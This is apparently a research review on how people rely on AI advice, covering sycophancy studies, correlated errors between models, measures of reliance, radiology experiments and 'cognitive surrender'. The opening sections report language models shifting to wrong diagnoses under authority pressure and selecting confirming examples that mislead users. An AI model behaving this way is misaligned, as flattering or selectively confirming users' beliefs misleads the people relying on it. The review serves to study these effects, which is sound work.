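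Fang and colleagues tested what happens when someone suggests a wrong diagnosis after the model has given its own. They attributed the suggestion either to experienced clinicians or to neighbours without medical training, and added no new findings. On medical exam cases, the models' final answers were right 51.5% of the time after the neighbours' suggestion and 29.8% after the clinicians'. Every model did worse after the clinicians' suggestion, by 4.6 to 38.2 percentage points overall. Part of this gap came from other differences in wording. When the researchers changed only the description of the source, GPT-5-mini's accuracy was 64.9% with clinicians and 71.8% with neighbours, a gap about half as large as before. The seven models were mostly small and none was among the strongest available, so these effects may differ in size for the best current systems.

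A model can reasonably give a clinician's opinion more weight than a neighbour's, because the clinician's is better evidence. *BASIL* (2025) therefore compares how much a model's answer shifts with how much it should shift under Bayes' rule, and still finds sycophantic shifts. But even a model that updated perfectly on the doctor's opinion would give her a poor second opinion, because its answer would already include her view.

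A model can also mislead without stating anything false. Batista and Griffiths had 557 people try to discover a rule about sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but a person might guess that they go up by two. If a chatbot offers 8-10-12, the example fits both the guess and the rule. If the chatbot always picks examples that fit the guess, they are equally likely whether the guess is right or wrong (a likelihood ratio of 1), so the person learns nothing from them. But someone who thinks the chatbot picks at random will become more confident, because random even numbers rarely go up by two. Batista and Griffiths prove that an ideal Bayesian who wrongly believes the examples are random grows more and more confident in the guess without, on average, getting closer to the truth.

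In a number puzzle, 5.9% of participants had found the rule after three rounds with an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot, compared with 29.5% of those who saw randomly chosen even numbers. The rate was 8.4% with a chatbot instructed to confirm people's guesses and 11.8% with one instructed to flatter them. The ordinary chatbot raised people's confidence about as much as the deliberately sycophantic ones. A doctor who asks for evidence in favour of her suspicion could get true facts selected in a similar way, though a diagnosis is very different from a number puzzle.

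*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) suggests why models lean toward what users already believe. People check an answer more often when it surprises them, and checking hurts less reliable models most, so these models do best by staying close to the user's beliefs. If this is right, an answer far from the user's expectation is evidence that the model is reliable on that topic.

Training a model to be less sycophantic may also reduce its useful updating. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) finds that the two rely on partly overlapping components inside the model. It is simpler for the doctor to give the model her findings, including those that count against her suspicion, and ask for a diagnosis before revealing her own. If she has already revealed it, she can open a new conversation and state the opposite view. If the model agrees with both views, neither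 agreement is evidence. An institution can measure how often the model agrees with true opinions and with false ones by testing it on cases with known answers, with an opinion of either kind attached to each.

### A second model as a second opinion

People can also check a model's answer by asking a different company's model. The more often the two models give the same wrong answer to a question, the less their agreement adds as evidence.

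Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 four-option questions right. If their errors are independent and they pick wrong options at random, they are both right on 64 questions and share a wrong answer on one or two. An answer they agree on is then right 98% of the time. Now suppose they are both wrong on ten questions and give the same wrong answer on six of those. They are both right on 70, so an answer they agree on is right in 70 of 76 cases, or 92%. That is better than the 80% from one model, but the chance of error is about four times what someone would expect if they assumed independence.

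*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. If they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options, they would have matched 33% of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A doctor who picks the two best models available may therefore get less independent opinions than if she picked two mediocre ones.

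Later work suggests that this hasn't gone away:

| Work | Models and task | Shared errors | Result of combining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | Nine models judging whether one sentence follows from another | All nine wrong on 5.1% of items | Majority right on 72.0%, best model on 71.8% |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) | 15 models on legal questions | Models that err choose the same wrong option 87% of the time | Majority right on 84.3%, best model on 90.5% |
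| Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* | 67 models on mathematics problems | All 67 wrong on 5.2% of problems | No vote or choice among the answers can exceed 94.8% |

Kohli converts the correlation between models' errors into a number of independent votes. With k models and an average correlation of φ, the number is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Nine models whose errors have a correlation of 0.39 provide about as much evidence as 2.2 independent models. Adding more models of the same kind could never raise that number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Their agreement was still informative, since a typical model alone was right only 68% of the time. Some of the shared errors may be disputable, because the answer counted as correct was the one most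 of 100 human annotators chose.

Chen shows that the average correlation between pairs of models isn't enough to work out how often all of them fail together. On the mathematics problems, a standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 models would fail on about 2% of problems, less than half the actual rate. The actual rate is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems. A user who wants to know how often all the models fail together has to count those cases directly.

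The problem also affects recent systems on real patients. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) tested seven systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on 32 cases that doctors had picked because they expected pattern matching to fail on them. All seven systems failed on 11 cases. On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong option, and all seven missed the same second fracture on one hip X-ray. Because the cases were selected for difficulty, the failure rates don't apply to ordinary patients, but doctors are most likely to want a second opinion on cases like these.

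Models also share errors when they are asked for a number instead of a choice. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.65 between different models' errors when 15 small models made rough numerical estimates. Averaging the estimates reduces the random part of the error but leaves the part the models share.

Before relying on a second model, a hospital can test both models on cases with known outcomes and count how often they agree and how often the agreed answer is wrong. It should choose a second model that fails on different cases from the first, even if a more accurate one is available. When the two models disagree, at least one is wrong, which is a good reason to review the case. When they agree on an important case, a blood test or a colleague's examination of the patient will usually add more than a third model,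 because it provides evidence that none of the models had.

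## How is reliance on a model measured?

To measure how much a doctor relies on a model, researchers need to know both the doctor's final answer and what the doctor would have answered without the model. Final answers alone show little, because doctors and models usually agree. A doctor who never opens the model's report and one who always copies it will give the same answer for most patients.

### The usual experiment

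In most experiments, a participant judges a case alone, sees the model's answer, and then keeps or changes their own. Psychologists have long used this design to study how people take advice from each other. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI and found that 20 used a design like this, with two or more steps. Four studies showed the advice together with the question, and some of these also included a stepwise version.

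In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each participant classified 16 reviews. After giving a first answer on a review, they saw the model's prediction and could change their answer. They earned 12 cents for every correct decision and did not learn which answers were right.

The choice of cases affects what such an experiment can show. The model was right about 86% of reviews overall, but the researchers chose the 16 reviews in the experiment so that it was right about half of them. People working alone were right about 55% of the time. If their errors were independent of the model's, the model would be right in 83% of disagreements on ordinary reviews, but only 45% in this experiment. Someone who rarely switched to the model's answer was therefore behaving sensibly for these 16 reviews,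 but would do badly by doing the same on ordinary ones.

### What researchers count

In the earlier example, the doctor and the model judge 1,000 patients for pneumonia. They agree on 800 patients and are right about 750 of them. Of the 200 they disagree about, the model is right about 150 and the doctor about 50. If the doctor sees the model's answers and switches to them for 90 of the 150 and 20 of the 50, she ends up right about 870 patients, compared with 800 alone and 900 if she had always followed the model.

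The agreement rate is the share of all final answers that match the model's. Hers is 91%, but it would have been 80% if she had never looked at the model, so a high rate doesn't necessarily show heavy reliance. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) object to several popular measures because none of them accounts for the person's first answer.

The switching rate measures her reliance on the model as the share of disagreements in which she adopts the model's answer. Here she switched in 110 of 200 disagreements, or 55%. Some papers divide the switches by all cases, which would give 11%, so a reader has to check which version a paper uses.

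When the answers are numbers, researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's estimate − first estimate|

If a doctor starts at 30%, sees the model's estimate of 70% and settles on 40%, the weight is 10/40, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the model, and 1 means she adopted its number. Because the formula uses absolute distances, the weight would also be 0.25 if she had moved away from the model's estimate, to 20%.

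The correct weight to give a model's prediction depends on how much of the model's evidence the doctor already has, and it can be more than 1. For example, half of all patients might be ill, with a doctor putting the chance that her patient is ill at 80% and a model putting it at 90%. If the two estimates are based on entirely separate evidence, she should move to about 97%, which is a weight of 1.7.

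None of these measures shows whether switching helped. Schemmer and colleagues therefore sort disagreements into four outcomes, according to who was right and what the person did. For the doctor, the counts are:

| | Model right, first answer wrong | Model wrong, first answer right |
|---|---|---|
| She switches | 90 (rightly switches) | 20 (wrongly switches, or over-reliance) |
| She keeps her answer | 60 (wrongly keeps, or under-reliance) | 30 (rightly keeps) |

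They summarise each column with one rate. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in the left column where she rightly switches, 90 of 150. Relative self-reliance is the share in the right column where she rightly keeps her answer, 30 of 50. Both rates are 60% here, and perfect scores would be 100%.

Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the person's first answer already matches the model's, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the model or on their own judgment. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) also leave these cases out in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*. Ten of the 22 studies in the review use an older method that compares only the advice and the final answer. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (2024) states the definition behind this method, that anyone who follows incorrect advice over-relies. Under that definition, the 50 patients whom the doctor and the model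 both misjudged from the start would also count as over-reliance, although the model didn't change the doctor's answers.

Each rate can be misleading on its own. Schemmer and colleagues found a relative self-reliance of 72% among participants who got no explanations from the model, and took this as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But the participants' relative AI reliance was only 30%. They switched in 30% of the cases where the model was right and in 28% of those where it was wrong. They hardly distinguished good advice from bad, and kept their correct answers mainly because they seldom changed any answer.

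### Why trust questionnaires measure something else

Many studies also ask people how much they agree with statements such as "I think I can trust the AI". The answers measure an attitude, but reliance is a behavior. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank's adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. A doctor can also trust a model in general but reject its answer for one patient.

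In one experiment, relative AI reliance rose from 30% to 39% when the model highlighted the words behind its prediction, but average trust stayed at about 4.4 on a seven-point scale.

Trust and reliance are related. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that people who reported more trust in the system followed its advice more often. The correlation was 0.43, so differences in trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they did so. Within each of the three groups, which saw different kinds of explanation, the correlation was negative, however, though in one group it could easily have been chance. Whatever caused the reversal, a trust score would have been a poor substitute for counting how often people followed the advice.

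Interviews suggest one reason why people's reliance on AI can differ from their trust in it. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) distrusted AI because of its invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but still relied on it heavily. They trusted human experts more but faced social barriers to asking them. Making a model more accurate, or experts more trusted, would not remove those barriers.

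### The objection to judging by results

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that reliance should not be judged by whether the advice turned out to be right. A doctor who follows a model that is right in 90% of similar cases has decided well, even if the model is wrong about this patient. Judging by the outcome would count her decision as over-reliance, though she could not have known the model was wrong.

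Counting by results also fails to distinguish people who follow the model too often from people who follow it about as often as they should but in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues point out that this leads to contradictory conclusions. In many experiments, people with a model do better than people alone but worse than the model alone, which suggests that they should have followed it more. Yet when researchers count the errors, they often find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, and conclude that people followed the model too much.

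Their framework treats the final decision as a choice between two answers, the person's first answer and the model's. It uses the following quantities:

- The **reliance level** is the share of disagreements in which the person chooses the model's answer.
- The **rational baseline** is the better of two expected results, that of always following the model and that of always keeping one's own answer.
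- The **rational benchmark** is the expected result of an ideal Bayesian who sees everything the person sees and makes the better choice in each case. This ideal decision-maker's reliance level is the appropriate one.
- **Reliance loss** is what a person would lose by following the model as often as she actually does, if she picked the best cases in which to follow it.
- **Discrimination loss** is the rest of the gap between her result and the benchmark. It comes from following the model in the wrong cases.

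### One hundred disagreements

Suppose a doctor and a model disagree on a yes-or-no question about each of 100 patients, so exactly one of them is right each time. The model is right in 70 cases. A visible cue, such as a sharp image, is present in 60 of the cases, and the model is right in 54 of those. In the other 40, the model is right in only 16 and the doctor in 24.

She would get 70 answers right by always following the model and 30 by always keeping her own, so the rational baseline is 70. If she follows the model only when the cue is present, she gets 54 right with the cue and 24 without it, for a total of 78. Nothing else she can see helps her tell good advice from bad, so 78 is the rational benchmark and 60% is the appropriate reliance level.

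Now suppose she follows the model in 60 cases chosen at random. She can expect to be right in 42 of those (70%) and in 12 of the 40 where she keeps her own answer (30%), for a total of 54. Her reliance level is exactly appropriate, but she does much worse than if she had always followed the model. Her entire loss of 24 answers is discrimination loss.

| What she does | Times she follows the model | Right answers | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss | Wrongly switches | Wrongly keeps |
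|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the cue | 60 | 78 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 16 |
| Always follows | 100 | 70 | 8 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Follows at random | 60 | 54 | 0 | 24 | 18 | 28 |
| Never follows | 0 | 30 | 48 | 0 | 0 | 70 |

The last two columns show the usual counts. The doctor who follows at random wrongly switches in 18 of the 30 cases where the model is wrong and wrongly keeps her answer in 28 of the 70 where it is right. A researcher would report over-reliance of 60% and under-reliance of 40%, and might advise her to follow the model less, or more. Neither change would solve her problem, which is that she ignores the cue. Even the doctor who uses the cue perfectly gets a relative AI reliance of 77% and a relative self-reliance of 80%, as if her 22 mistakes had been avoidable.

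Guo and colleagues measure both losses by their effect on results, because the distance from the appropriate reliance level can be misleading. A doctor who follows the model in 80 cases, including all 60 with the cue, gets 74 right and loses four correct answers. If she follows it in 40 cases, all with the cue, she gets 62 right and loses 16. Both are 20 points from the appropriate level, but she loses four times as many correct answers by following the model too rarely, because it is nearly always right when the cue is present and only slightly worse than she is when the cue is absent.

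The paper then divides each loss by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, which is eight right answers here. The doctor who follows at random therefore has a discrimination loss of 3. Dividing by the gap allows comparison between tasks with different payoffs, but it would be impossible if no cue existed, because the gap would be zero. Losses expressed as right answers per 100 disagreements are easier to interpret.

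*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) separates the same two faults differently, using signal detection theory, which distinguishes how readily a person says yes from how well she tells one kind of case from another. Across ten datasets, people who disagreed with a model switched to its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. Both figures would rise if people followed the model more readily, and the gap between them would widen if people were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

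### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied their framework to data from three well-known experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with different kinds of help from a model. The model was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by overruling it. The experiment therefore had little chance of showing that people with the model could outperform the model alone. Telling participants how accurate the model was helped them more than highlighting words in the review. Reliance loss was similar for both displays, but discrimination loss was lower when participants were told the model's accuracy.

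In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from a model that was about as accurate as they were. The model's explanations did not improve their results, and the researchers suspected over-reliance. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the model more often than the ideal decision-maker would, but this lowered their results very little. Nearly all of their shortfall from the ideal came from following the model on the wrong questions. Helping people recognise the questions the model gets wrong could therefore have improved their results far more than warning them to trust it less.

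Fogliato and colleagues had people predict whether defendants would be rearrested. Some saw the model's prediction together with the question, and others gave their own estimate before seeing it. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy. According to the reanalysis, people who answered first had less reliance loss but slightly more discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought them closer to following the model the right number of times, without helping them choose when to follow it.

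These results depend on an estimate of what an ideal decision-maker could have known. When every case is a different text, each text appears with only one outcome, so a benchmark fitted directly to the data gets every case right. In the example above, it would score 100 instead of 78, and the doctor who uses the cue perfectly would seem to lose 22 answers. This brings back the hindsight that the framework is supposed to remove. Guo and colleagues used this method for their main results and describe it as an upper bound. They reached the same conclusions after grouping similar cases, which gives a lower bound. The direction of the findings is therefore more reliable than the exact size of the discrimination loss.

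### What the framework needs

The framework assumes that the researcher knows what each result is worth to the decision-maker. This is reasonable in an experiment that pays for every right answer, but in a hospital the appropriate reliance level also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose that in the 40 cases without the cue, the model always predicts "ill" and the doctor always predicts "healthy". The model is right in 16 of them, so 40% of these patients are ill. If a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, the doctor should treat any patient whose chance of being ill is above 20%, so she should follow the model and treat all 40. The appropriate reliance level rises from 60% to 100%, although neither the model's accuracy nor the doctor's has changed.

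Measures that compare people's answers before and after they see a model's advice need a first judgement that the model has not influenced. Many real systems show the prediction at once, so there is no such judgement to record. Even when an experiment collects a first answer before showing the advice, earlier rounds may have influenced that answer. Von Felten and colleagues had 46 people diagnose fictitious patients over many rounds, and noticed that repeated use of the model could affect the answers people gave before seeing its advice. If a person gradually learns to answer as the model does, disagreements become rarer and the measures miss much of the model's influence. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, avoided this by collecting first answers to all 30 questions before anyone saw any advice.

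The framework allows only two choices, the person's first answer or the model's. Guo and colleagues leave other cases to later work, such as a doctor who first estimates 30%, sees the model's estimate of 70% and settles on 45%, or one who orders another test. They also note that discrimination loss has two possible causes, since a person may misjudge how likely the model is to be right or how likely she is to be right herself. Better information about the model would help only with misjudgments of the model.

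### How far researchers agree

Researchers have not settled on a common set of measures. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies published since 2018 and found three competing views of appropriate reliance. Ten studies judged users' final answers against the AI's advice, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and two examined whether the technology dominates its users, for better or worse. The most common measure was plain accuracy, used in 16 studies, followed by over-reliance in 13 and relative AI reliance in ten. Their list of measures in use does not include reliance loss or discrimination loss.

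"Appropriate" reliance has several meanings. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the model together do better than either alone. By that standard, a doctor with no cue to when the model is wrong could never rely on it appropriately, because at best she could follow it every time and match its 70 right answers. Schemmer and colleagues accept that she should do this when the model's errors have no pattern, but they set that case aside.

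Campagner and colleagues criticise Guo and colleagues' definition because it covers following the model but not rejecting its wrong answers. This is fair criticism of the reliance level alone, since the doctor who follows the model at random has a perfect level. But they overlook discrimination loss, which rises whenever she accepts advice that she had good reason to reject. They make a better point about relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, which are less certain because each uses only some of the cases. With 30 cases in which the model is wrong, chance alone typically moves a relative self-reliance of 80% by about seven percentage points.

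Studies that use the same term can also report very different numbers for the same behaviour. Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as the number of wrong switches divided by all disagreements. For the doctor who follows at random, that is 18 of 100, or 18%. Dividing instead by the cases in which the model was wrong gives 18 of 30, or 60%. Comparisons are harder still because 20 of the 22 studies tested novices, often on tasks unrelated to their work.

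## What do people do when they are shown a model's prediction?

Agarwal and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays to see how experts use a model's predictions in their own field. The radiologists worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the X-ray and a model's predictions, with the X-ray and the patient's clinical history, and with all three. For each patient, they estimated the probability of several abnormalities and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results concern two of these abnormalities, cloudy patches in the lungs and abnormalities in and around the heart.

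The researchers wanted to know what a radiologist would have said about the same patient without the model, but radiologists can't forget a prediction once they have seen it, so the researchers ran three versions of the experiment. In the first, 159 radiologists never saw the same patient twice. In the second, 33 radiologists read every patient under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings. In the third, the remaining 35 read each X-ray without the prediction and then again with it. The order of the conditions had no detectable effect on accuracy.

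Most of these abnormalities have no definitive test, so a panel of five chest specialists judged whether each one was present. Each specialist gave a probability after seeing the X-ray and the clinical history, and an abnormality counted as present if the average was above 50%. "Accurate" here means close to the panel's verdict.

### Accurate predictions without an average benefit

The model had an AUROC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying it. The best combination of a radiologist's estimate and the model's would have reached 0.88. But when the radiologists saw the predictions, their accuracy did not improve on average, even though their probabilities moved about 18% closer to the model's. The clinical history did help, reducing the average distance from the panel's verdict by 4%.

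The predictions had no average effect because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. Radiologists became more accurate when the model was confident that an abnormality was absent, but less accurate when its predicted probability was in the middle of the range. Predictions also helped radiologists who had been unsure on their own, but made those who had been confident that nothing was wrong less accurate. Good's theorem implies that an ideal Bayesian with correct beliefs about the model would not expect such losses, so the radiologists must have made mistakes in using the predictions.

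Distrust doesn't seem to be the explanation. Only 16% of participants said afterwards that the model was inaccurate. Lack of effort is not a likely explanation either, since the chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy made no clear difference.

### Two mistakes in updating

To find the mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a modified version of Bayes' rule to the radiologists' answers:

updated odds = (own odds)^d × (likelihood ratio of the prediction)^b

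If b and d are both 1 and the likelihood ratio is correct, this is Bayes' rule. If b is smaller than d, the radiologist gives the model's evidence too little weight compared with her own, which the paper calls automation neglect. She can also use the wrong likelihood ratio if she ignores the overlap between her evidence and the model's, because she then uses the ratio that would be right for someone who had not seen the X-ray.

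In the version that fitted best, radiologists made both mistakes. They ignored the shared evidence, and they gave the model's prediction a weight of 0.26 and their own opinion a weight of 0.88.

Suppose an abnormality affects 10% of patients. A radiologist sees a suspicious shadow on an X-ray and estimates a 50% probability that the patient has the abnormality. The model has detected the same shadow and predicts 30%. For someone who has not seen the X-ray, this prediction has a likelihood ratio of about 3.9, as in the earlier example. But among patients whose X-rays lead this radiologist to estimate 50%, a prediction as low as 30% may be twice as common in those without the abnormality as in those with it. If so, the likelihood ratio for her is one half, and she should lower her estimate.

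| How she uses the model's 30% | Her estimate afterwards |
|---|---|
| Correctly | 33% |
| Right likelihood ratio, too little weight | 46% |
| Wrong likelihood ratio, full weight | 79% |
| Wrong likelihood ratio, too little weight | 59% |

If her only mistake is giving the model too little weight, her new estimate falls between her old one and the correct one. If it crosses her decision threshold, the correct estimate is across it too, so any decision she changes is a change for the better. Ignoring shared evidence can instead move her estimate in the wrong direction, from 50% to 59% when it should be 33%. Giving the model too much weight could also do harm by moving her estimate past the correct one, but that was not the typical mistake in this experiment.

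The radiologists' actual answers show the same pattern. When the model gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they raised their own estimates on average, although correct updating would have lowered them. The researchers also sorted the radiologists' assessments by comparing the likelihood ratio that ignores shared evidence with the correct one:

| Likelihood ratio that ignores shared evidence | Share of assessments | Effect of seeing the prediction |
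|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no stronger than it should be | 25% | 9.5 points closer to the panel |
| Right direction, but too strong | 52% | 3.2 points further away |
| Wrong direction | 23% | 4.2 points further away |

Weighted by their shares, the three effects add up to almost nothing, which matches the average result.

When the model was confident that an abnormality was absent, radiologists lowered their estimates and became more accurate. So they don't only ever revise upwards for fear of lawsuits over missed findings, although that would explain why middling predictions raised their estimates.

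### Assigning each case to one party

Given these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues ask who should decide each case: the model alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the model's prediction. They value a radiologist's time at $10 per patient. From the radiologists' own recommendations, they estimate that a false alarm is about half as bad as a missed case, which implies a decision threshold of one third.

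For cloudy patches in the lungs, the model should decide nearly every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100. If the cost is very high, radiologists should be involved in about half the cases, mostly without seeing the model's prediction. When the model was confident, seeing its prediction helped radiologists, but they still did worse than the model alone because they moved only partway toward its prediction. When the model was uncertain, they did better without seeing its prediction. If radiologists updated their judgments perfectly, they would look at the prediction in many more cases.

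This advice depends on the mistakes continuing, as the paper acknowledges. It also requires software that hides the model's uncertain predictions from the radiologist. A doctor who always sees the prediction and makes the final decision can't follow the policy exactly, but she can give a confident "absent" more weight than she otherwise would, and be wary of raising her own estimate because of a middling probability. The results are also averages, and 48% of the radiologists did improve with the model.

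### How far the radiology result reaches

The panel's verdict could be wrong. If the model detected something that all five specialists missed, the experiment would count that as the model's error. The participants were also radiologists and may share the panel's blind spots, which would overstate their accuracy relative to the model's. The main pattern remained when the researchers tried several other standards, including one based on the other participants' assessments and one limited to cases where the panel's view was clear. This makes it unlikely that a few borderline cases produced the result, but a panel of radiologists still can't reveal mistakes that radiologists in general make.

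The model, CheXpert, dates from 2019, and Agarwal and colleagues first released their results in 2023. A current model would probably be more accurate and give fewer middling predictions, so the lack of an average benefit is weak evidence about today's tools. The two mistakes are more likely to persist with a newer model, because they concern how people use a probability. But CheXpert gives only a number, and a system that also pointed to the shadow behind its prediction might make it easier for doctors to notice that they had already taken the shadow into account. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their advice applies to generative AI, and whether training or longer experience would correct the mistakes.

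### When the advice is deliberately wrong

The radiologists gave a fairly good model too little weight, but in other experiments people followed a bad one. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that are rarely described online, so that the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always gave a wrong answer. Participants could always decline to answer.

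In the first four of the five experiments, participants who had access to AI could choose whether to consult it on each question. In the fifth, its answer appeared automatically. In the last three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for "I don't know".

| Experiment | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
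|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Second | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Third, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With AI available, people almost never said "I don't know", and they got fewer questions right. So they must have got some questions wrong that they would have got right alone. In the third experiment, participants also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Unpaid participants without AI gave an average rating of 29.6, close to the 28% of questions they answered correctly. Those with AI gave an average rating of 75.9 and answered 10% correctly.

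Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In the fourth experiment, paid participants without AI were right on about 46% of the questions they chose to answer, so they roughly broke even. Those with AI were right on about 17% and lost around 6 cents per question.

Payment made people somewhat more careful. In the fourth experiment, they consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions with payment and 5.3 without it, and payment made them say "I don't know" a little more often. Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that AI would weaken payment's effect on people's willingness to say "I don't know", but found no evidence of this in any of the three experiments. Payment and AI seemed to act separately, and AI had a much larger effect.

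The researchers argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. This judges people by the outcome, which Guo and colleagues object to. The participants did not know that someone had picked the questions to mislead the model. Several leading models often answered the same questions correctly, except for the hardest one, so it was not foolish to expect a chatbot to know about films.

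The effect of payment is better evidence that people were making a mistake. In the fifth experiment, payment doubled the share of correct answers among people who saw the AI's answer, from 7% to 14%, even though the advice was the same. Payment made no difference without the AI. Some participants therefore had knowledge that they didn't use unless they were paid. This design has not been used to test how people would behave with a model that is usually right.

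### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition and reasoning. Shaw and Nave distinguish this from using a calculator, where a person hands over one step but keeps thinking about the problem. Their three experiments used seven puzzles, each with an obvious wrong answer and a correct one that takes some thought. Participants could ask a GPT-4o chatbot, which had hidden instructions to give the correct answer on some puzzles and the obvious wrong one on others.

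In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a laboratory, about two thirds of them with access to the chatbot. People without access solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with access solved 71.0% when the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Those with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, their answer matched its advice 92.7% of the time if the advice was right and 79.8% if it was wrong.

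The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were ones that people tend to give anyway and the experiment did not record participants' own answers before they saw the advice. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure, but it includes puzzles on which participants did not open the chat. If having the chatbot available did not affect accuracy on those puzzles, wrong advice still lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points when people asked for it.

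Access to the chatbot raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, but their accuracy rose only from 46% to about 51%, averaged over right and wrong advice. People who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident. People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

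In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle lowered accuracy with and without the chatbot. In the third, some participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and were told after each puzzle whether they were right. When the advice they asked for was wrong, these participants rejected it 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the group without payment or feedback.

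| Share of puzzles solved | Without the chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Shaw and Nave conclude that payment and feedback reduced surrender without eliminating it. The rate at which people rejected advice supports this, but wrong advice lowered accuracy, compared with working unaided, by about 12 percentage points without payment and feedback and by about 19 with them. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from people solving the puzzles better themselves rather than from getting better at spotting bad advice. These differences are imprecise because each person did only one puzzle without the chatbot.

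Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best choice. In an interview for *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026), Shaw said the experiments cleanly demonstrate the effect but don't show how people use AI in everyday life. The puzzles are an unusually hard test because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that feel right.

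A model's help can make people's confidence more informative. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), eleven radiologists judged cases with and without a model. The researchers checked whether each radiologist was right more often when more confident. Two of the eleven met the researchers' standard for this alone, and eight did with the model's support.

### When the displayed confidence is wrong

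If people can't tell whether an answer is right, they may judge it by the confidence displayed with it. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 126 people recognising cities from photos. Each person answered first, then saw a model's suggestion with its confidence as a percentage, and could change their answer. The model was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average displayed confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

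| Average confidence displayed | Rate of adopting the model's advice | Gain in accuracy over first answers |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 points |

People followed the displayed number closely, and a mismatch of ten points in either direction lowered their accuracy by around five points. Even after a practice phase, only 26% of those with the overconfident model and 29% of those with the underconfident one noticed that anything was wrong.

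In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants during practice whether the model was overconfident or underconfident and showed them which answers had been right. About three quarters now recognised the problem. They followed the overconfident model's wrong advice less often, but they also rejected more of its correct advice, and their final accuracy did not clearly improve. The best response to a model that overstates its confidence by ten points is to subtract ten points, but participants came to doubt the predictions themselves, which were as accurate as before.

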